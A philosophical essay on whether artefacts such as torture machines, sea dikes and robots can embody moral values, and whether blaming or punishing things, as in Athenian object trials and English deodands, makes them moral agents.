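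The more serious objection is that von Wright chose the wrong effects. The agony that Kafka's machine causes is its purpose, not a side-effect. A heater that fills the room with fumes does have a harmful side-effect, but that gives people a reason to stop using it that way and engineers a reason to redesign it. Franssen would call such a heater poor rather than evil. He also considers Langdon Winner's argument that nuclear power requires such strict security that it pushes a society away from democracy. He thinks the argument is too speculative and criticises a form of life rather than a kind of artefact.

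Von Wright's criterion could refer to main effects instead, so that an artefact is bad if people overwhelmingly use it to do harm. Franssen tests this with a case in which criminals commit all their violence with guns, and guns are also the only weapon the police have against them. The police would rather not shoot, and when they must, they try to incapacitate rather than kill. Most use of guns would then be criminal, but Franssen thinks it would be perverse to let the criminals' behaviour decide whether the guns of the police are bad. He allows that a world without guns might be preferable, but given that guns exist, he finds it reasonable to make enough of them for the police.

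Franssen rejects the criterion that an artefact is bad only if every possible use of it is bad, because this would make badness depend on how imaginative people are. Some landmines, for example, jump about a metre into the air before they explode. They cause messy wounds that are hard to treat, which fills the enemy's hospitals and destroys morale. It is difficult to think of a decent use for such a mine, but somebody may find one, and may even find one for Kafka's machine. Discovering that the machine could also decorate leather would not show that it had never been bad.

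Franssen concludes that a morally bad artefact is one that is wrong to design because its purpose is bad. Instruments of torture are bad by this standard, but most ordinary weapons are not, since a designer could intend a gun, for example, purely for self-defence.

The proposal fits Dancy's account well, because designing is how people bring a kind of artefact into existence. It also separates the design from later uses. A designer makes unlimited copies possible but has no control over what people do with them. Someone could therefore think it would be right to use an existing instrument of torture in some extreme emergency, and still think that nobody should have designed it.

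Nobody can read a thing's purpose off its physical shape, so Franssen turns to how engineers work. They start with what the customer needs and translate it into *functional requirements*, an exact statement of what the product must be able to do. They then work out specifications, such as its materials and dimensions. Franssen locates an artefact's badness in its functional requirements. A designer of jumping landmines might object that the requirements include only a casing that rises one metre before it explodes. Franssen replies that the designer has a duty to find out why it must rise one metre. Without knowing that, nobody could say whether half a metre or two metres would do just as well. Knowing the purpose also clears an engineer who has to make a blade that cuts easily through human skin, if the blade is for a surgeon.

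The atomic bomb is a harder case. Franssen thinks Britain and the United States were arguably right to develop it, because they had good grounds to fear that Nazi Germany might do so, and that Germany would have been wrong to develop it. But he denies that the Allied bomb would have been good and the German one bad. Designers on both sides would have had roughly the same task, to cause an explosive chain reaction of splitting atoms, and the design requirements would not have included either side's wider aims. He finds it consistent to hold that developing the bomb was not wrong, that the bomb was not bad in itself, and that dropping two in August 1945 was "utterly wrong".

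This seems too lenient about the bomb. "Cause an explosive chain reaction" is the kind of neutral wording that Franssen won't accept from the designer of the mine. The answer to why the explosion had to be so large would have been about destruction on a huge scale. Franssen himself describes the bomb that way later in the chapter, where he calls nuclear weapons "at best necessary evils". He could reply that planning terrible destruction may not be wrong when the alternative is worse, but the designer of the jumping mine could say the same about a just war. The functional requirements show what a thing is for, but somebody still has to judge whether that purpose is bad, and people who disagree about war will disagree about that.

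Franssen admits that his definition needs more work. There is a compelling reason not to build a washing machine from a faulty blueprint, but the result would be a poor washing machine, not an evil one. For an artefact to be morally bad, the reason against designing it must therefore come from its purpose. This requirement leaves a gap. A company might knowingly sell a heater that will poison some families, because a safe one would cost more to make. Designing the heater would clearly be wrong, but poisoning people is not part of its purpose, so on Franssen's account it is only a poor heater. He can still condemn the company, and that may be all the families would want.

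### Why good artefacts are harder to name

Most people can quickly name an evil artefact but find it harder to think of a strikingly good one. Franssen's account seems to imply that good artefacts are everywhere, because most artefacts make people's lives go at least slightly better, and that is a reason to create them. He accepts this, adding only that "should be designed" must mean there are strong reasons to design the thing if the option arises; nobody blames James Watt, for example, for failing to invent the dynamo.

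Franssen finds a limited asymmetry between good and bad artefacts. An artefact is bad only if bad intentions shaped its requirements, which he compares to being "tainted by human badness", but it can be good without good intentions behind it. Many useful things exist only because a company saw a market for them, and the good they do is enough to make them good, provided that no bad intentions went into the design. This may be why good artefacts are less memorable, since something like a paper clip does a little good without showing anyone's kindness.

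Franssen argues that guns are neither good nor bad, because people widely use them for both good and bad purposes, and nothing in their design hinders either use or marks one as the proper one. Franssen therefore thinks that technology is neutral in the case of guns, though not in the case of every artefact.

He also asks who has the reasons that make an artefact good or bad. His example is a public litter bin whose inviting design attracts more litter than other bins do. This gives designers a reason to make such bins and towns a reason to install them, but a passer-by with a sandwich wrapper has no more reason to use the inviting bin than the plain one beside it. Similarly, the reasons against torturing someone with an ordinary toolbox are just as strong as the reasons against using a purpose-built device. The special badness of the device gives those who might design it a reason not to.

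### Values in a sea dike

Van de Poel and Kroes reach a similar view from the practical question of whether engineers can build moral values into products, as supporters of Value Sensitive Design want them to. This is possible only if products can embody values. The *neutrality thesis* is the opposing view that people can use artefacts for good or bad ends, but the artefacts themselves carry no moral value.

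To find out what the thesis denies, van de Poel and Kroes classify values in two ways. Something has *final* value for its own sake and *instrumental* value as a means. An *intrinsic* value depends only on the thing's own properties, while an *extrinsic* value depends partly on its relations to other things or people. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of value.

| | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
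|---|---|---|
| Final | What a thing would be worth for its own sake in any surroundings | A mother's wedding ring, which matters for its own sake because it was hers |
| Instrumental | Usefulness that depends only on the thing's own make-up, if there is any | A knife's usefulness to someone who needs to cut |

Van de Poel and Kroes set aside both kinds of instrumental value because defenders of neutrality already accept that knives are useful, and usefulness may not be a real value anyway. A sharp knife gives people a reason to cut only if they already have one, and that reason doesn't come from the knife. Van de Poel and Kroes also set aside intrinsic final value because no artefact could plausibly have it. A knife is a knife partly because of its function, which depends on people's intentions, and without its relation to those intentions it is only a piece of metal. The neutrality thesis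 is interesting only if it denies that artefacts can embody *extrinsic final* values.

Van de Poel and Kroes's first counterexample is a sea dike. Its function is to stop the sea from flooding the land behind it, which they find hard to distinguish from keeping the people there safe. Legal standards and design methods for dikes are also based on safety. By contrast, a knife may help to keep somebody healthy, but its function is cutting, and the makers of ordinary knives don't design them for health. Similarly, a museum may use a hygrometer, which measures humidity, to protect its paintings, but that is not the hygrometer's function. Van de Poel and Kroes conclude that the dike embodies safety, while the knife and the hygrometer embody no final value.

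In general, they hold that an artefact embodies a value if somebody designed it for that value and, as a result, its designed properties can help to achieve that value in suitable circumstances. They offer this as a sufficient condition and leave open whether it is necessary.

People often confuse three kinds of value an artefact can have. The *intended* value is what the designers aim at, the *embodied* value is what the design can deliver, and the *realised* value is what results in practice. Suppose engineers plan a dike to protect a town. If they make it too low to hold back an ordinary winter storm, they intended safety but the dike doesn't embody it. If they make it high enough, the dike embodies safety, but that safety is not realised if the council then neglects the dike for thirty years and the town floods.

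The same account covers bad values. Winner described overpasses on Long Island that the planner Robert Moses supposedly had built too low for buses to pass under, to keep poor and black people away from the beaches. Other scholars dispute the story, but van de Poel and Kroes treat it as a conceivable case. They think such bridges would embody racism and give people a reason to condemn them as well as the planner. If buses could in fact pass under the bridges, only his intentions would deserve condemnation.

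### Too many values to choose from

Pitt rejects all this. He defines a value as a person's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Artefacts have no motives, so on this definition they have no values. He recognises that his conclusion could seem to follow only from how he defines values, and he gives two further arguments.

One argument is that nobody can find the value in the artefact. Pitt imagines a drawing of one of Moses's bridges and asks where the value is. Someone might point to the number for the bridge's height, but the drawing contains many numbers, including the depth of the roadbed. The finished bridge contains bricks and stones, and Pitt asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. If nobody can locate them, he thinks, saying that the bridge embodies them is only a metaphor.

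This test would rule out too much. Nobody can weigh a bridge's function either, but a bridge is still for crossing something. Van de Poel and Kroes claim that an artefact's values depend on how its properties relate to the reasons people had for designing it, so inspecting the stones alone won't settle whether that claim is right. Part of their disagreement with Pitt is verbal. They don't think a dike endorses safety, and Pitt doesn't deny that Moses's prejudice, if he had it, could explain the height of the bridges.

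Pitt's main argument is that even if values could get into artefacts, each artefact would contain so many that nobody could pick out any of them except arbitrarily. For example, a company sees a request for a product that must not exceed a certain weight, size and price. Managers decide to bid, a team argues over the design, and other people approve, change, manufacture and sell it. Every decision involves values. When someone claims that an artefact embodies values, Pitt's reaction is to "shrug and say 'so what?'" He gives the example of the F-16 fighter jet, which delights the crowd when it flies over his university's football matches and can also kill people.

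The argument is a good warning against attributing all of a founder's beliefs to a product. But a design can involve many values without all of them shaping it equally. People can choose between values in a non-arbitrary way by asking how the design would have differed without each one. The builders of Kafka's machine might have used better metal if they had cared less about cost, but there would have been no machine if nobody had wanted to hurt convicts. Football crowds enjoy the F-16, but a wish to entertain them explains very little about how the aircraft is built. Costa and Andrade also criticise each of Pitt's arguments and defend van de Poel and Kroes's proposal.

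Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi (2025) support Pitt in *The Ethics of Technology*, where they compare his later work with David Morrow's. Morrow argues that technology is not neutral because it changes people's incentives by making some actions easier and others harder. It therefore influences behaviour, with good or bad results that may not depend on what users know or intend. One of his examples is social media that encourage addictive use.

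Mirzamohammadi and Taqavi reply that this shows that design influences behaviour, not that technologies have values in themselves. That seems right, since an icy road also makes some actions harder and nobody thinks ice embodies a value. They also prefer Pitt's view because it assigns responsibility to users, societies and institutions, whereas they think Morrow puts too much on designers. This is a weaker argument for neutrality, because someone can call a machine evil and still hold its designers, its buyers and the government that licensed it responsible. Calling the machine neutral doesn't settle how they should share the blame.

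### When values change after the design

Some critics of neutrality also doubt that an artefact's values depend on what its designers intended. Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, objects that accounts based on designers' intentions make embodied values hard to know and don't allow them to change. For example, someone who digs up an unfamiliar device has no access to its designers' intentions. Klenk proposes looking instead at *affordances*, the actions that an artefact makes more likely in given circumstances. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, agrees that accounts based on designers' intentions have shortcomings.

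*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) reports the criticism that designers can't simply identify stable values and build them into a product, because technology and values change each other. Its own example is emergency crews who work with swarms of autonomous machines. Because the machines don't tire, institutions may come to expect continuous readiness and value it more highly than before, even if no designer intended this.

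Van de Poel and Kroes can answer part of this, because they already accept that an artefact's realised value may differ from its embodied value, and they want designers to monitor what happens in use. Their account is less helpful if the standard for what counts as safe or ready has changed. Franssen can say a little more, because he holds that a fact can be a reason whether or not anyone recognises it. On that view, an instrument of torture was bad even when courts approved of it, and people later came to see the reason against making it.

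Another recent reply, *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), rejects the claim that the theory of computing has no ethical content because it is mathematics. One of its examples is differential privacy, a mathematical approach to protecting individuals' data. Its early developers treated privacy as a technical necessity out of ethical concern. As with the sea dike, the value helps to determine what the method has to do, but it would still be strange to call the mathematics virtuous.

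### Whether an evil machine can be blamed or wronged

Suppose Pitt is wrong and Kafka's machine really is evil. Concluding that it has moral status would still require the premise that whatever is morally bad can be blamed or wronged. This premise is tempting because people who call a person evil usually think that the person can be blamed.

On Franssen's account, though, a machine is bad because *people* have a compelling reason not to design it. An evil person has usually had reasons to act differently and failed to act on them, and others blame the person for that failure. The machine had no such reasons to ignore, so the account gives no basis for saying that it failed in this way. Whether the fact that people do blame things could make up for this is a separate question.

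The judgement leads back to people, but it isn't just a judgement about the designer. If a dictator forces an engineer to design the machine by threatening to kill her children, she may deserve no blame, but the machine is still one that nobody should bring into existence. Conversely, if someone designed an ordinary kitchen knife in order to commit a murder with it, Franssen would condemn the designing and the murder, but not the knife. The statement that the machine is evil also applies to anyone who finds the blueprint after the designer is dead, since that person has the same reason not to build it. Reading "that is an evil weapon" to mean only that certain people did evil in making or using it misses this, because the statement is about a kind of thing and gives guidance to everybody who could make one.

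The embodied-value account may seem to offer more support for the view that artefacts can be wronged. Van de Poel and Kroes write of *final* value, and a moral patient also matters for its own sake. The sea dike embodies a final value, so people may seem to owe it something.

But the value here is the safety of the people who live behind the dike. Safety may matter for its own sake, but the dike matters for the sake of those people. If everybody moved away for good and left nothing of value behind, safety would give nobody a reason to repair the dike, and letting the sea break through would not wrong it. Van de Poel and Kroes sometimes write as if the artefact itself had final value, and the example of the wedding ring suggests that objects can have it. Even then, the ring matters because of whose it was, and we can have a reason to look after something without owing it care. Cherished objects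 need a fuller discussion, but dikes are not usually cherished in this way.

Kafka's machine is an even less promising candidate for a moral patient. Its badness gives people reasons to reject it and perhaps to destroy it. Destroying the machine would wrong it only if it had some other feature that made this so, such as an ability to suffer.

Programs that contain explicit moral values might seem different from dikes and torture machines. Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that most arguments against the neutrality thesis have used technologies without AI, and that AI provides a better case against it. Developers can give an artificial agent representations of moral values, for example through a computational model of morality or ethical instructions in its prompt. These values then help guide what the system does, whereas the value of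 safety does not guide what a dike does.

This strengthens the case that artefacts can embody values, but it doesn't establish that the system is morally responsible for its conduct. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes two ways to align autonomous systems with human values. Developers could try to create artificial moral agents that share those values, or encode values and priority rules to guide the system's choices. The second approach is popular partly because the first is difficult, and even a genuine moral agent might have values that differ from ours.

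A lending program with a built-in rule against racial discrimination may well embody fairness, since its developers designed it to treat applicants fairly and it can do so. If the developers delete the rule to increase profits, the applicants it then rejects because of their race have a complaint against the company. They would also have a complaint against the program, but only if it could understand why the rejections were unfair and act on that understanding. The presence or absence of the rule doesn't show whether the program can do this.

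## Whether blaming or punishing a thing makes it a moral agent

People have sometimes not only called things evil but put them on trial. In classical Athens, a court heard cases against stones and pieces of iron that had fallen on someone and killed him. In England until 1846, a coroner's jury could declare a cart, a horse or a railway engine forfeit because it had caused a death. People have rarely treated things more like agents than this, so the two practices are a good test of whether treating a thing as an agent shows that it is one.

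### Stones on trial in Athens

One of Athens's five homicide courts sat beside the Prytaneum, the building that housed the city's common hearth. According to Hyde's *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, it tried killings by animals, objects and unknown people. The judges sat in the open air, as they did in every murder trial, because they feared pollution from sharing a roof with the accused. If the judges found an object guilty, the Athenians threw it out of their territory.

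In one of Antiphon's speeches, a youth was practising with the javelin when it hit and killed a boy who was watching. The boy's father accused the youth. According to Hyde, the blame had to lie with the youth, the boy or the javelin, and the answer determined which court would hear the case. The statesman Pericles and the sophist Protagoras are said to have spent a whole day arguing about such a question.

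This seems to make the javelin a candidate for blame just as two human beings are, but an Athenian could support the practice without believing that javelins had minds. In *Early Forms of Liability*, the opening lecture of *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes quotes the orator Aeschines, who mentions banishing "voiceless and mindless things" as an everyday matter.

The trials had other purposes. According to Hyde, the Greeks thought that a killing disturbed the community's moral balance, and that plague or drought would follow unless somebody or something was punished for it. They also thought they had to appease the dead man's avenging spirit. Under Plato's *Laws*, the nearest relative must appoint a neighbour as judge, and by doing so clears himself and his family of guilt. Thunderbolts are exempt from trial because the gods send them.

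Hyde retells a story about a bronze statue of Theagenes, a famous athlete from the island of Thasos. After Theagenes died, an old enemy came every night to whip the statue, until it fell on him and killed him. The enemy's sons prosecuted the statue, and the Thasians found it guilty and threw it into the sea. Then their crops failed. The oracle at Delphi hinted that they had forgotten Theagenes, fishermen happened to bring up the statue in a net, and the famine ended once it was back in the marketplace. The Thasians worry about what will happen to their land if they mishandle the death, and nobody in the story asks whether the statue meant to fall.

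Much of the Athenian procedure was more like carting contaminated soil beyond a town's boundary than like a modern criminal trial. A town that does this isn't blaming the soil. Hyde thinks a belief that objects were alive and responsible probably lay behind the trials when they began, but he considers them ceremonial by historical times.

Holmes puts more weight on revenge, which is closer to blame. In early Roman law, a victim could sue the current owner of the offending animal or slave, even if someone else had been the owner when the damage occurred. Holmes infers that the law was aimed at the offender, and that payment by the owner began as a way to buy off vengeance. He compares this to the hatred of whatever causes pain, which "leads even civilized man to kick a door when it pinches his finger". But someone who kicks a door seldom thinks, a minute later, that the door treated him badly.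 Holmes says that anger at lifeless things would have been brief unless people had also imagined them as persons.

Holmes also warns that a rule often outlives the belief that produced it, and that people then invent new reasons for keeping it. Trials of objects are therefore poor evidence of what people at the time believed about them. Some lawyers did ask whether a thing could be guilty, and they sometimes decided it could not. An old Scottish law book that Holmes quotes let the king take a wild horse that carried its rider into the water and drowned him. But if the rider had spurred a tame horse into the water, the horse was not at fault and the king could not take it. The king also could not take a mill whose wheel had crushed a man, because a dead thing cannot commit a felony.

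### The deodand

Under English law, an animal or object that caused somebody's death became a *deodand*, from the Latin for "to be given to God". Butler (2020) explains in *Carts, Ships, and Trains* that the proceeds were meant to go to pious causes, usually through the king's almoner, to benefit the souls of the king, all his subjects and the dead. Juries decided what counted as a deodand and what it was worth. The only principle mentioned in both the legal treatises and the court records is that the thing had to be moving when it caused the death.

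The records suggest that many of the people involved were thinking about money. In 1313 a merchant's servant, Simon Basil, lost his footing in the dark and drowned in a river with £50 of his master's silver sewn into his shirt. The bishop of Ely had the right to collect deodands in that district, and his officials declared that the money had caused the death. The merchant petitioned the king and got the money back. Butler thinks the officials simply wanted the £50.

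Juries also used their discretion to be kind. When a fulling mill killed a man in 1377, the jurors declared forfeit only the part that had been moving, worth three shillings, which let the miller keep his livelihood. When an epileptic boy fell from a ship on to some rocks in 1386, the jury blamed the rocks and valued them at fourpence. Another man was trying to unfasten a boat when the manure heap he was standing on gave way, and he drowned. The jury cleared the boat and blamed the bottom of the heap, which it valued at nothing.

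Juries sometimes seem to have used the forfeiture of an object to punish a person. In 1336 a drunken sailor slipped while climbing down a rope, and the jurors valued the rope at ten shillings, more than the price of a decent cow. Butler wonders whether they were penalising the shipmaster for failing to control his crew. In 1272 a man climbed into a church belfry to look for two pigeons and fell through an opening. The jury forfeited his ladder, although he was no longer on it when he fell. The local prior had taken the ladder without permission, and Kirton-Darling, in *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, thinks the verdict may have been an informal penalty for unsafe conduct.

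Deodands could also help the bereaved. In 1837 a stuntman, Robert Cocking, died when his parachute failed to open. The jury declared the parachute a deodand, and the Treasury let it go to a fund for his widow. This suggests that the jurors wanted to do more than condemn the parachute.

The railways brought much larger awards. On Christmas Eve 1841 a train hit a landslide at Sonning. The company had placed the third-class coaches near the engine, and the heavy goods behind crushed them, killing nine people. Kirton-Darling reports that the jury set a deodand of £1,000, a forfeiture formally directed at objects, but attached "great blame" to the company.

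Higher courts often struck down such awards. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, described a fatal accident caused by a railwayman whom the company had kept on despite earlier serious offences. Wakley prepared the paperwork for a £2,000 deodand with great care, but the Court of Queen's Bench threw it out. He concluded that the law was useless for forcing companies to change. Butler attributes the deodand's abolition mainly to railway interests, which were tired of losing money to angry juries.

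Parliament passed two measures in 1846. From 1 September, *Deodands abolition* forbade juries to forfeit any chattel for a death. The *Fatal Accidents Act 1846* let families claim damages from a person whose "wrongful Act, Neglect, or Default" had caused the death. People could still hate an engine that had killed someone. But while a jury looking for a deodand had to find an object that moved, a court hearing one of the new claims had to find a person who had done wrong.

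### What resentment responds to

The history shows that people can punish things for reasons other than blame, but not what blame is or whether it could ever be appropriate towards a thing. Many philosophers start from *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson 1963), a lecture about whether people could still be responsible if everything they did were determined in advance. Strawson thinks both sides of that dispute have neglected the feelings people ordinarily have when they deal with one another, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt. He calls these *reactive attitudes*.

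His example is someone who treads on another person's hand. It may hurt just as much if he did it by accident while trying to help as if he did it out of contempt, but normally only the contempt would cause that kind of resentment. Similarly, a person who benefits from a neighbour's plan has no reason to be grateful if the neighbour never intended the benefit and even regrets it. Reactive attitudes therefore respond to what Strawson calls the quality of other people's wills, meaning their goodwill, ill will or indifference. They rest on a demand that others show some regard for us. When a bystander makes the same demand on behalf of somebody else, the result is moral indignation.

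Strawson distinguishes two ways people come to give up resentment. An *excuse*, as philosophers now call it, concerns the particular injury. "He didn't know" or "he was pushed" means the person may have had proper regard for others even though somebody got hurt. He is still a responsible agent, and people will resent him next time if he has no excuse. An *exemption* concerns the person. "He's only a child" means ordinary demands don't apply to him, or don't yet fully apply, and Strawson thinks the same of people whose mental illness leaves them deluded.

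People tend to take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude* towards someone who is exempt. They think about how to manage, treat, train or avoid him. Strawson says they may fight him but cannot quarrel with him. The attitude can include fear, repulsion, pity and some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude and the sort of anger people feel in a quarrel.

Suppose a delivery robot runs over a woman's foot, and her friend says that it didn't see her. This sounds like an excuse, which would be a reason to think the robot had proper regard for her after all. If the robot has neither regard nor disregard for anyone, the excuse is irrelevant and the robot is exempt from blame. The woman can still fear the robot, want it off the pavement and be furious with the firm that sent it out. People can also hate landmines while taking the objective attitude towards them, so strong feelings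 about a weapon don't show that people hold it responsible.

Strawson was writing about human beings and did not discuss machines, so his account doesn't rule out resenting one. But on his account, resentment would be appropriate only if the machine had attitudes towards people that could be good or bad, and if people could sensibly make demands of it.

### Actual blame and fitting blame

Someone who wants to get from blame to moral agency might argue very simply:

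1. People blame the robot.
2. Whatever people blame is a moral agent.
3. So the robot is a moral agent.

Line 2 implies that the manure heap is a moral agent. A defender could reply that the jurors didn't really blame the heap and only wanted to spare the boat's owner. That is probably true, but the defender then needs a way to tell real blame from blame that isn't real, and people sometimes withdraw even real blame. In 1299 a servant fell from his master's horse while watering it in the Thames, and drowned. Butler reports that the master refused to accept that the horse was to blame, because the servant had foolishly taken it into water that was too deep. The king ordered the sheriff to return the horse. If being blamed were enough to deserve blame, the master would have had no grounds to dispute who deserved it.

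A better argument uses *fitting* blame. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and being terrified of a harmless moth doesn't make the moth dangerous. Some of Strawson's readers think responsibility is related to blame in roughly this way, so that to be responsible for a wrong simply is to be a fitting target of resentment or indignation for it. Line 2 then becomes "whatever it is fitting to blame is a moral agent", which is plausible and may even be true by definition.

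But line 1 must also change, to the claim that the robot is a fitting target of blame. The fact that people blame it doesn't establish this. We would have to know whether the robot showed ill will or indifference, or could have understood why it should stop. These are questions about the abilities a moral agent needs, so the argument now depends on the nature of the machine and not just on people's attitudes. It might still succeed for some future machine, but only if the machine had those abilities.

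Defenders could reply by citing another part of Strawson's lecture. He thinks that the commitment to reactive attitudes is part of the framework of human life, and that it makes no sense to ask for a justification of the whole framework from outside. If people gradually come to resent robots as naturally as they resent each other, asking whether the robots deserve it may be equally misguided.

Strawson's text gives little support to this extension. He says that the framework as a whole cannot come up for review but particular cases within it can, and he spends much of the lecture on what makes people suspend their attitudes in such cases. Whether to include robots is a question about a particular case. People already exempt small children because of what they can't yet do, and they can apply the same standard to robots.

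If everybody in a town blamed the town hall lift for being late, and taught their children to do the same, the lift would still not be at fault, even after centuries, because nothing it did could count as ignoring or accepting their complaint. Someone who thinks responsibility is entirely a matter of social practice could consistently answer that the lift is responsible in this town. But "responsible" would then describe the town's habits, and a visitor who heard that the lift was responsible would learn nothing about the lift.

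### What studies of blame can show

Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012) studied people's responses to a robot that withheld a prize from them. Someone in that position who says the robot is to blame could mean that its mistake explains why they have no prize, that whoever programmed it did a bad job, or that it treated them unfairly and ought to have known better. Only the last of these is blame in Strawson's sense.

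To help separate these meanings, the researcher could ask the man whether he would feel differently if the robot apologised, whether he thinks it owes him an explanation, and whether he still blames it after an engineer has shown him the faulty line of code. If his blame then disappears, he may have been treating the robot as an agent only because he didn't know what else to blame.

Even crude questions show that people can attribute some aspects of agency to a thing without attributing others. Most of the computer science students in Friedman and Millett's study credited computers with some aspect of agency, such as deciding or intending, without implying that computers were morally responsible for errors.

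Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) studied people's wish to punish AI, and the history of the deodand suggests that such a wish could have many motives. Some people may want the system switched off so that it can't hurt anyone else. Others may want to comfort the victims or make the company pay. A person could have any of these aims and still regard the system as a piece of equipment.

Studies of this kind are useful for other purposes. If people blame a talking robot more readily than a silent one, a manufacturer could escape criticism by giving its products a voice, and a regulator would want to know that. Researchers can also use surveys to find out whether the public would accept a law that held only human beings liable. But these studies measure the blame people actually assign, which may not be fitting. If many people who understood a machine well and had thought carefully about it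 blamed it, that would be some evidence that the blame was fitting, because they might have noticed an ability that others had missed. But the blame would be fitting because of that ability, which a researcher could look for directly.

### Blaming things because it is useful

Some people may accept all this but still think blaming things is worthwhile because it has good results. Their best precedent is the maritime law that Holmes describes. He imagines that two ships, the Ticonderoga and the Melampus, collide, and that the Ticonderoga is entirely at fault. Its owner has leased it out and has no control over it, so nobody can sue him personally. Yet a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay for the damage. Chief Justice John Marshall described such a case as a proceeding against the vessel "for an offence committed by the vessel", while accepting that inanimate matter can commit no offence.

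The rule is useful when a ship's owners live abroad, because the ship may be the only thing of value within reach, and selling it saves the victims from having to seek a remedy in a foreign court. Holmes believes the rule descends from the older habit of punishing things, but he accepts that its good sense has helped to keep it alive. The rule doesn't require the ship to have done wrong. As Holmes says, "The ship has to pay for it" is a dramatic way of saying that somebody's property will be sold to make good a wrong that somebody else committed.

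In Strawson's lecture, a character he calls the pessimist objects more generally to justifying blame and punishment by their success in regulating behaviour, as some philosophers do. The pessimist says this success is "not even the right sort of basis" for these practices as people understand them. Blaming an innocent man might calm an angry crowd, but it wouldn't make him guilty. Similarly, blaming a robot might make its designers more careful, but it wouldn't make the robot any more at fault.

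McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's defence of responsibility as avowedly consequentialist, although others see him as hostile to arguments from usefulness. On her reading, his defence also emphasises natural attitudes and everyday practice. If that reading is right, good results may help to justify having a practice of blame at all, but it would still matter how the practice produces them. Blaming a careless driver can work because she understands the complaint, takes it seriously and drives differently, whereas seizing a ship works by influencing its owner, who doesn't want to lose it.

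A program that learns from its users' ratings is a harder case, because a bad rating may change what it does next, which can look like a response to criticism. But Strawson lists training among the responses that belong to the objective attitude, and a rating can improve the program's answers whether or not the program understands what was wrong with them. If it did understand, and changed for that reason, there would be something to blame. The improvement alone can't show whether the program changed because it understood.

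Blaming things can also have bad results. The medieval House of Commons repeatedly complained that deodands discouraged people from building ships. In 1381 it reported that foreign merchants were reluctant to trade in England because they could lose a vessel if somebody fell off it. As Butler notes, the king was unwilling to give up the income. If the case for blaming a thing rests on the results of blaming it, the case will depend on facts such as who collects the fine, which have no bearing on whether the thing is an agent.

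### Treating artefacts as if they were agents

In *Moral agency, moral responsibility, and artefacts*, Joel Parthemore and Blay Whitby (2012) take people's attitudes to machines seriously without concluding that the machines are full moral agents. Their conditions for moral agency are strict. In their view, a moral agent has to be alive in some substantive sense, aware of itself, and part of a culture with a morality. It also needs sophisticated concepts, including what they call a moral space of reasons, and some way to communicate its moral agency to others. They argue, however, that certain existing artefacts, some of them quite commonplace, require people to take a moral stance towards them, "as if they were moral agents", even though they lack moral agency.

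On a modest reading, people treat a device only as if it were a moral agent. When a satnav directs a driver into a closed road, she may naturally think of it as having given bad advice, and she would be right to ask whether to trust it next time. Treating its output as advice that she can weigh and reject keeps her alert, and she can do this while knowing that the satnav has no duty to be honest with her. On a bolder reading, she would owe the satnav the sort of hearing she owes a person who has misled her, but it is hard to see what would support that if the device lacks moral agency.

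In a later paper, *Artefactual ethics as opportunity for rethinking "natural" ethics*, Parthemore and Whitby define moral agency as the capacity to take responsibility for one's actions and be held responsible for them. They compare present artefacts to newborn babies, who also lack this capacity, but add that most babies will acquire it, while no amount of time or patience will turn present artefacts into moral agents. They think the trouble is that the machines can't make decisions or take responsibility except in a loosely metaphorical sense, not that people have given them the wrong moral rules.

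Parthemore and Whitby note that critics condemned a self-driving Uber car that failed to brake for a pedestrian in Arizona, yet people tend to excuse failures to act in themselves and in each other. They think people should hold themselves to the stricter standard. On this view, a harsh judgement of a machine can be useful evidence of the standards people endorse when they have no friend to protect, even though the machine can't be guilty of failing to meet them.

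Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, is more sceptical about the usual conditions for moral agency. They require freedom and consciousness, and he argues that nobody can check whether another being has either. In daily life, people instead treat others as responsible because of how those others appear and behave, and he thinks courts do the same, even if they claim otherwise. He therefore proposes that if a robot appears to have the capacities of a moral agent, people are justified in ascribing *virtual* moral agency and responsibility to it, whether or not it has a mind.

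He does not infer agency from effects or from value. A speed bump slows cars, but he sees no reason to call it responsible for that, and he can't see how being valued could make an object responsible for anything. He also does not accept every appearance as equally good. In 2009 he thought all existing robots failed the test, since none of them seemed to choose freely or use moral imagination. He held that until one did, people should blame the users and designers, who would have to show that they were not responsible.

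Chatbots can now apologise, give reasons and discuss their mistakes, so some machines may soon pass a test that once excluded them all, at least in the eyes of some users. This makes a weakness in the proposal more pressing. People rely on appearances when they judge each other, but they treat them as evidence of something further. If a defendant seemed rational at his trial and a scan later revealed a tumour that had been controlling his behaviour, the court would have a reason to reconsider the verdict, even though the way he appeared at the trial would not have changed. Coeckelbergh says that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, and the natural explanation is that they come closer to what the defendant was thinking.

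Companies also control how their machines appear, since, as Coeckelbergh observes, designers can give robots whatever mask they want. A firm could therefore make a product that looks remorseful after an accident, and on his account, the more convincing the remorse looked, the stronger the case would be for holding the product virtually responsible. He could reply that the firm may be responsible too, since he allows artificial and human agents to share responsibility. Even so, it would be strange if a firm could share the blame with its robot by making the robot look more remorseful.

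Coeckelbergh says that virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and punishment, so people should not try to *really* blame or punish a robot. It would be enough for the robot to appear unhappy, though he doubts that even this would do much good and thinks it might make society less humane. If virtual responsibility is a lesser kind than human responsibility, his account describes how people might reasonably behave around convincing machines, and a critic of machine agency could agree with most of it. But he applies the same idea to human beings, because their minds are hidden too. A man who betrays his friend would then also be only virtually responsible, and the friend should not really blame him. Coeckelbergh accepts part of this, and urges great caution in judging and punishing people. However, the friend has good evidence that the man knew what he was doing, and that evidence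 still counts even though it falls short of certainty.

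## Whether an artefact can be wronged

Soldiers bury two identical landmines. A child steps on one and loses a foot. A falling branch sets off the other, and nobody is hurt. Although only one mine did harm, it would be strange to think that anybody had owed either mine anything before it exploded, or had owed more to one than to the other.

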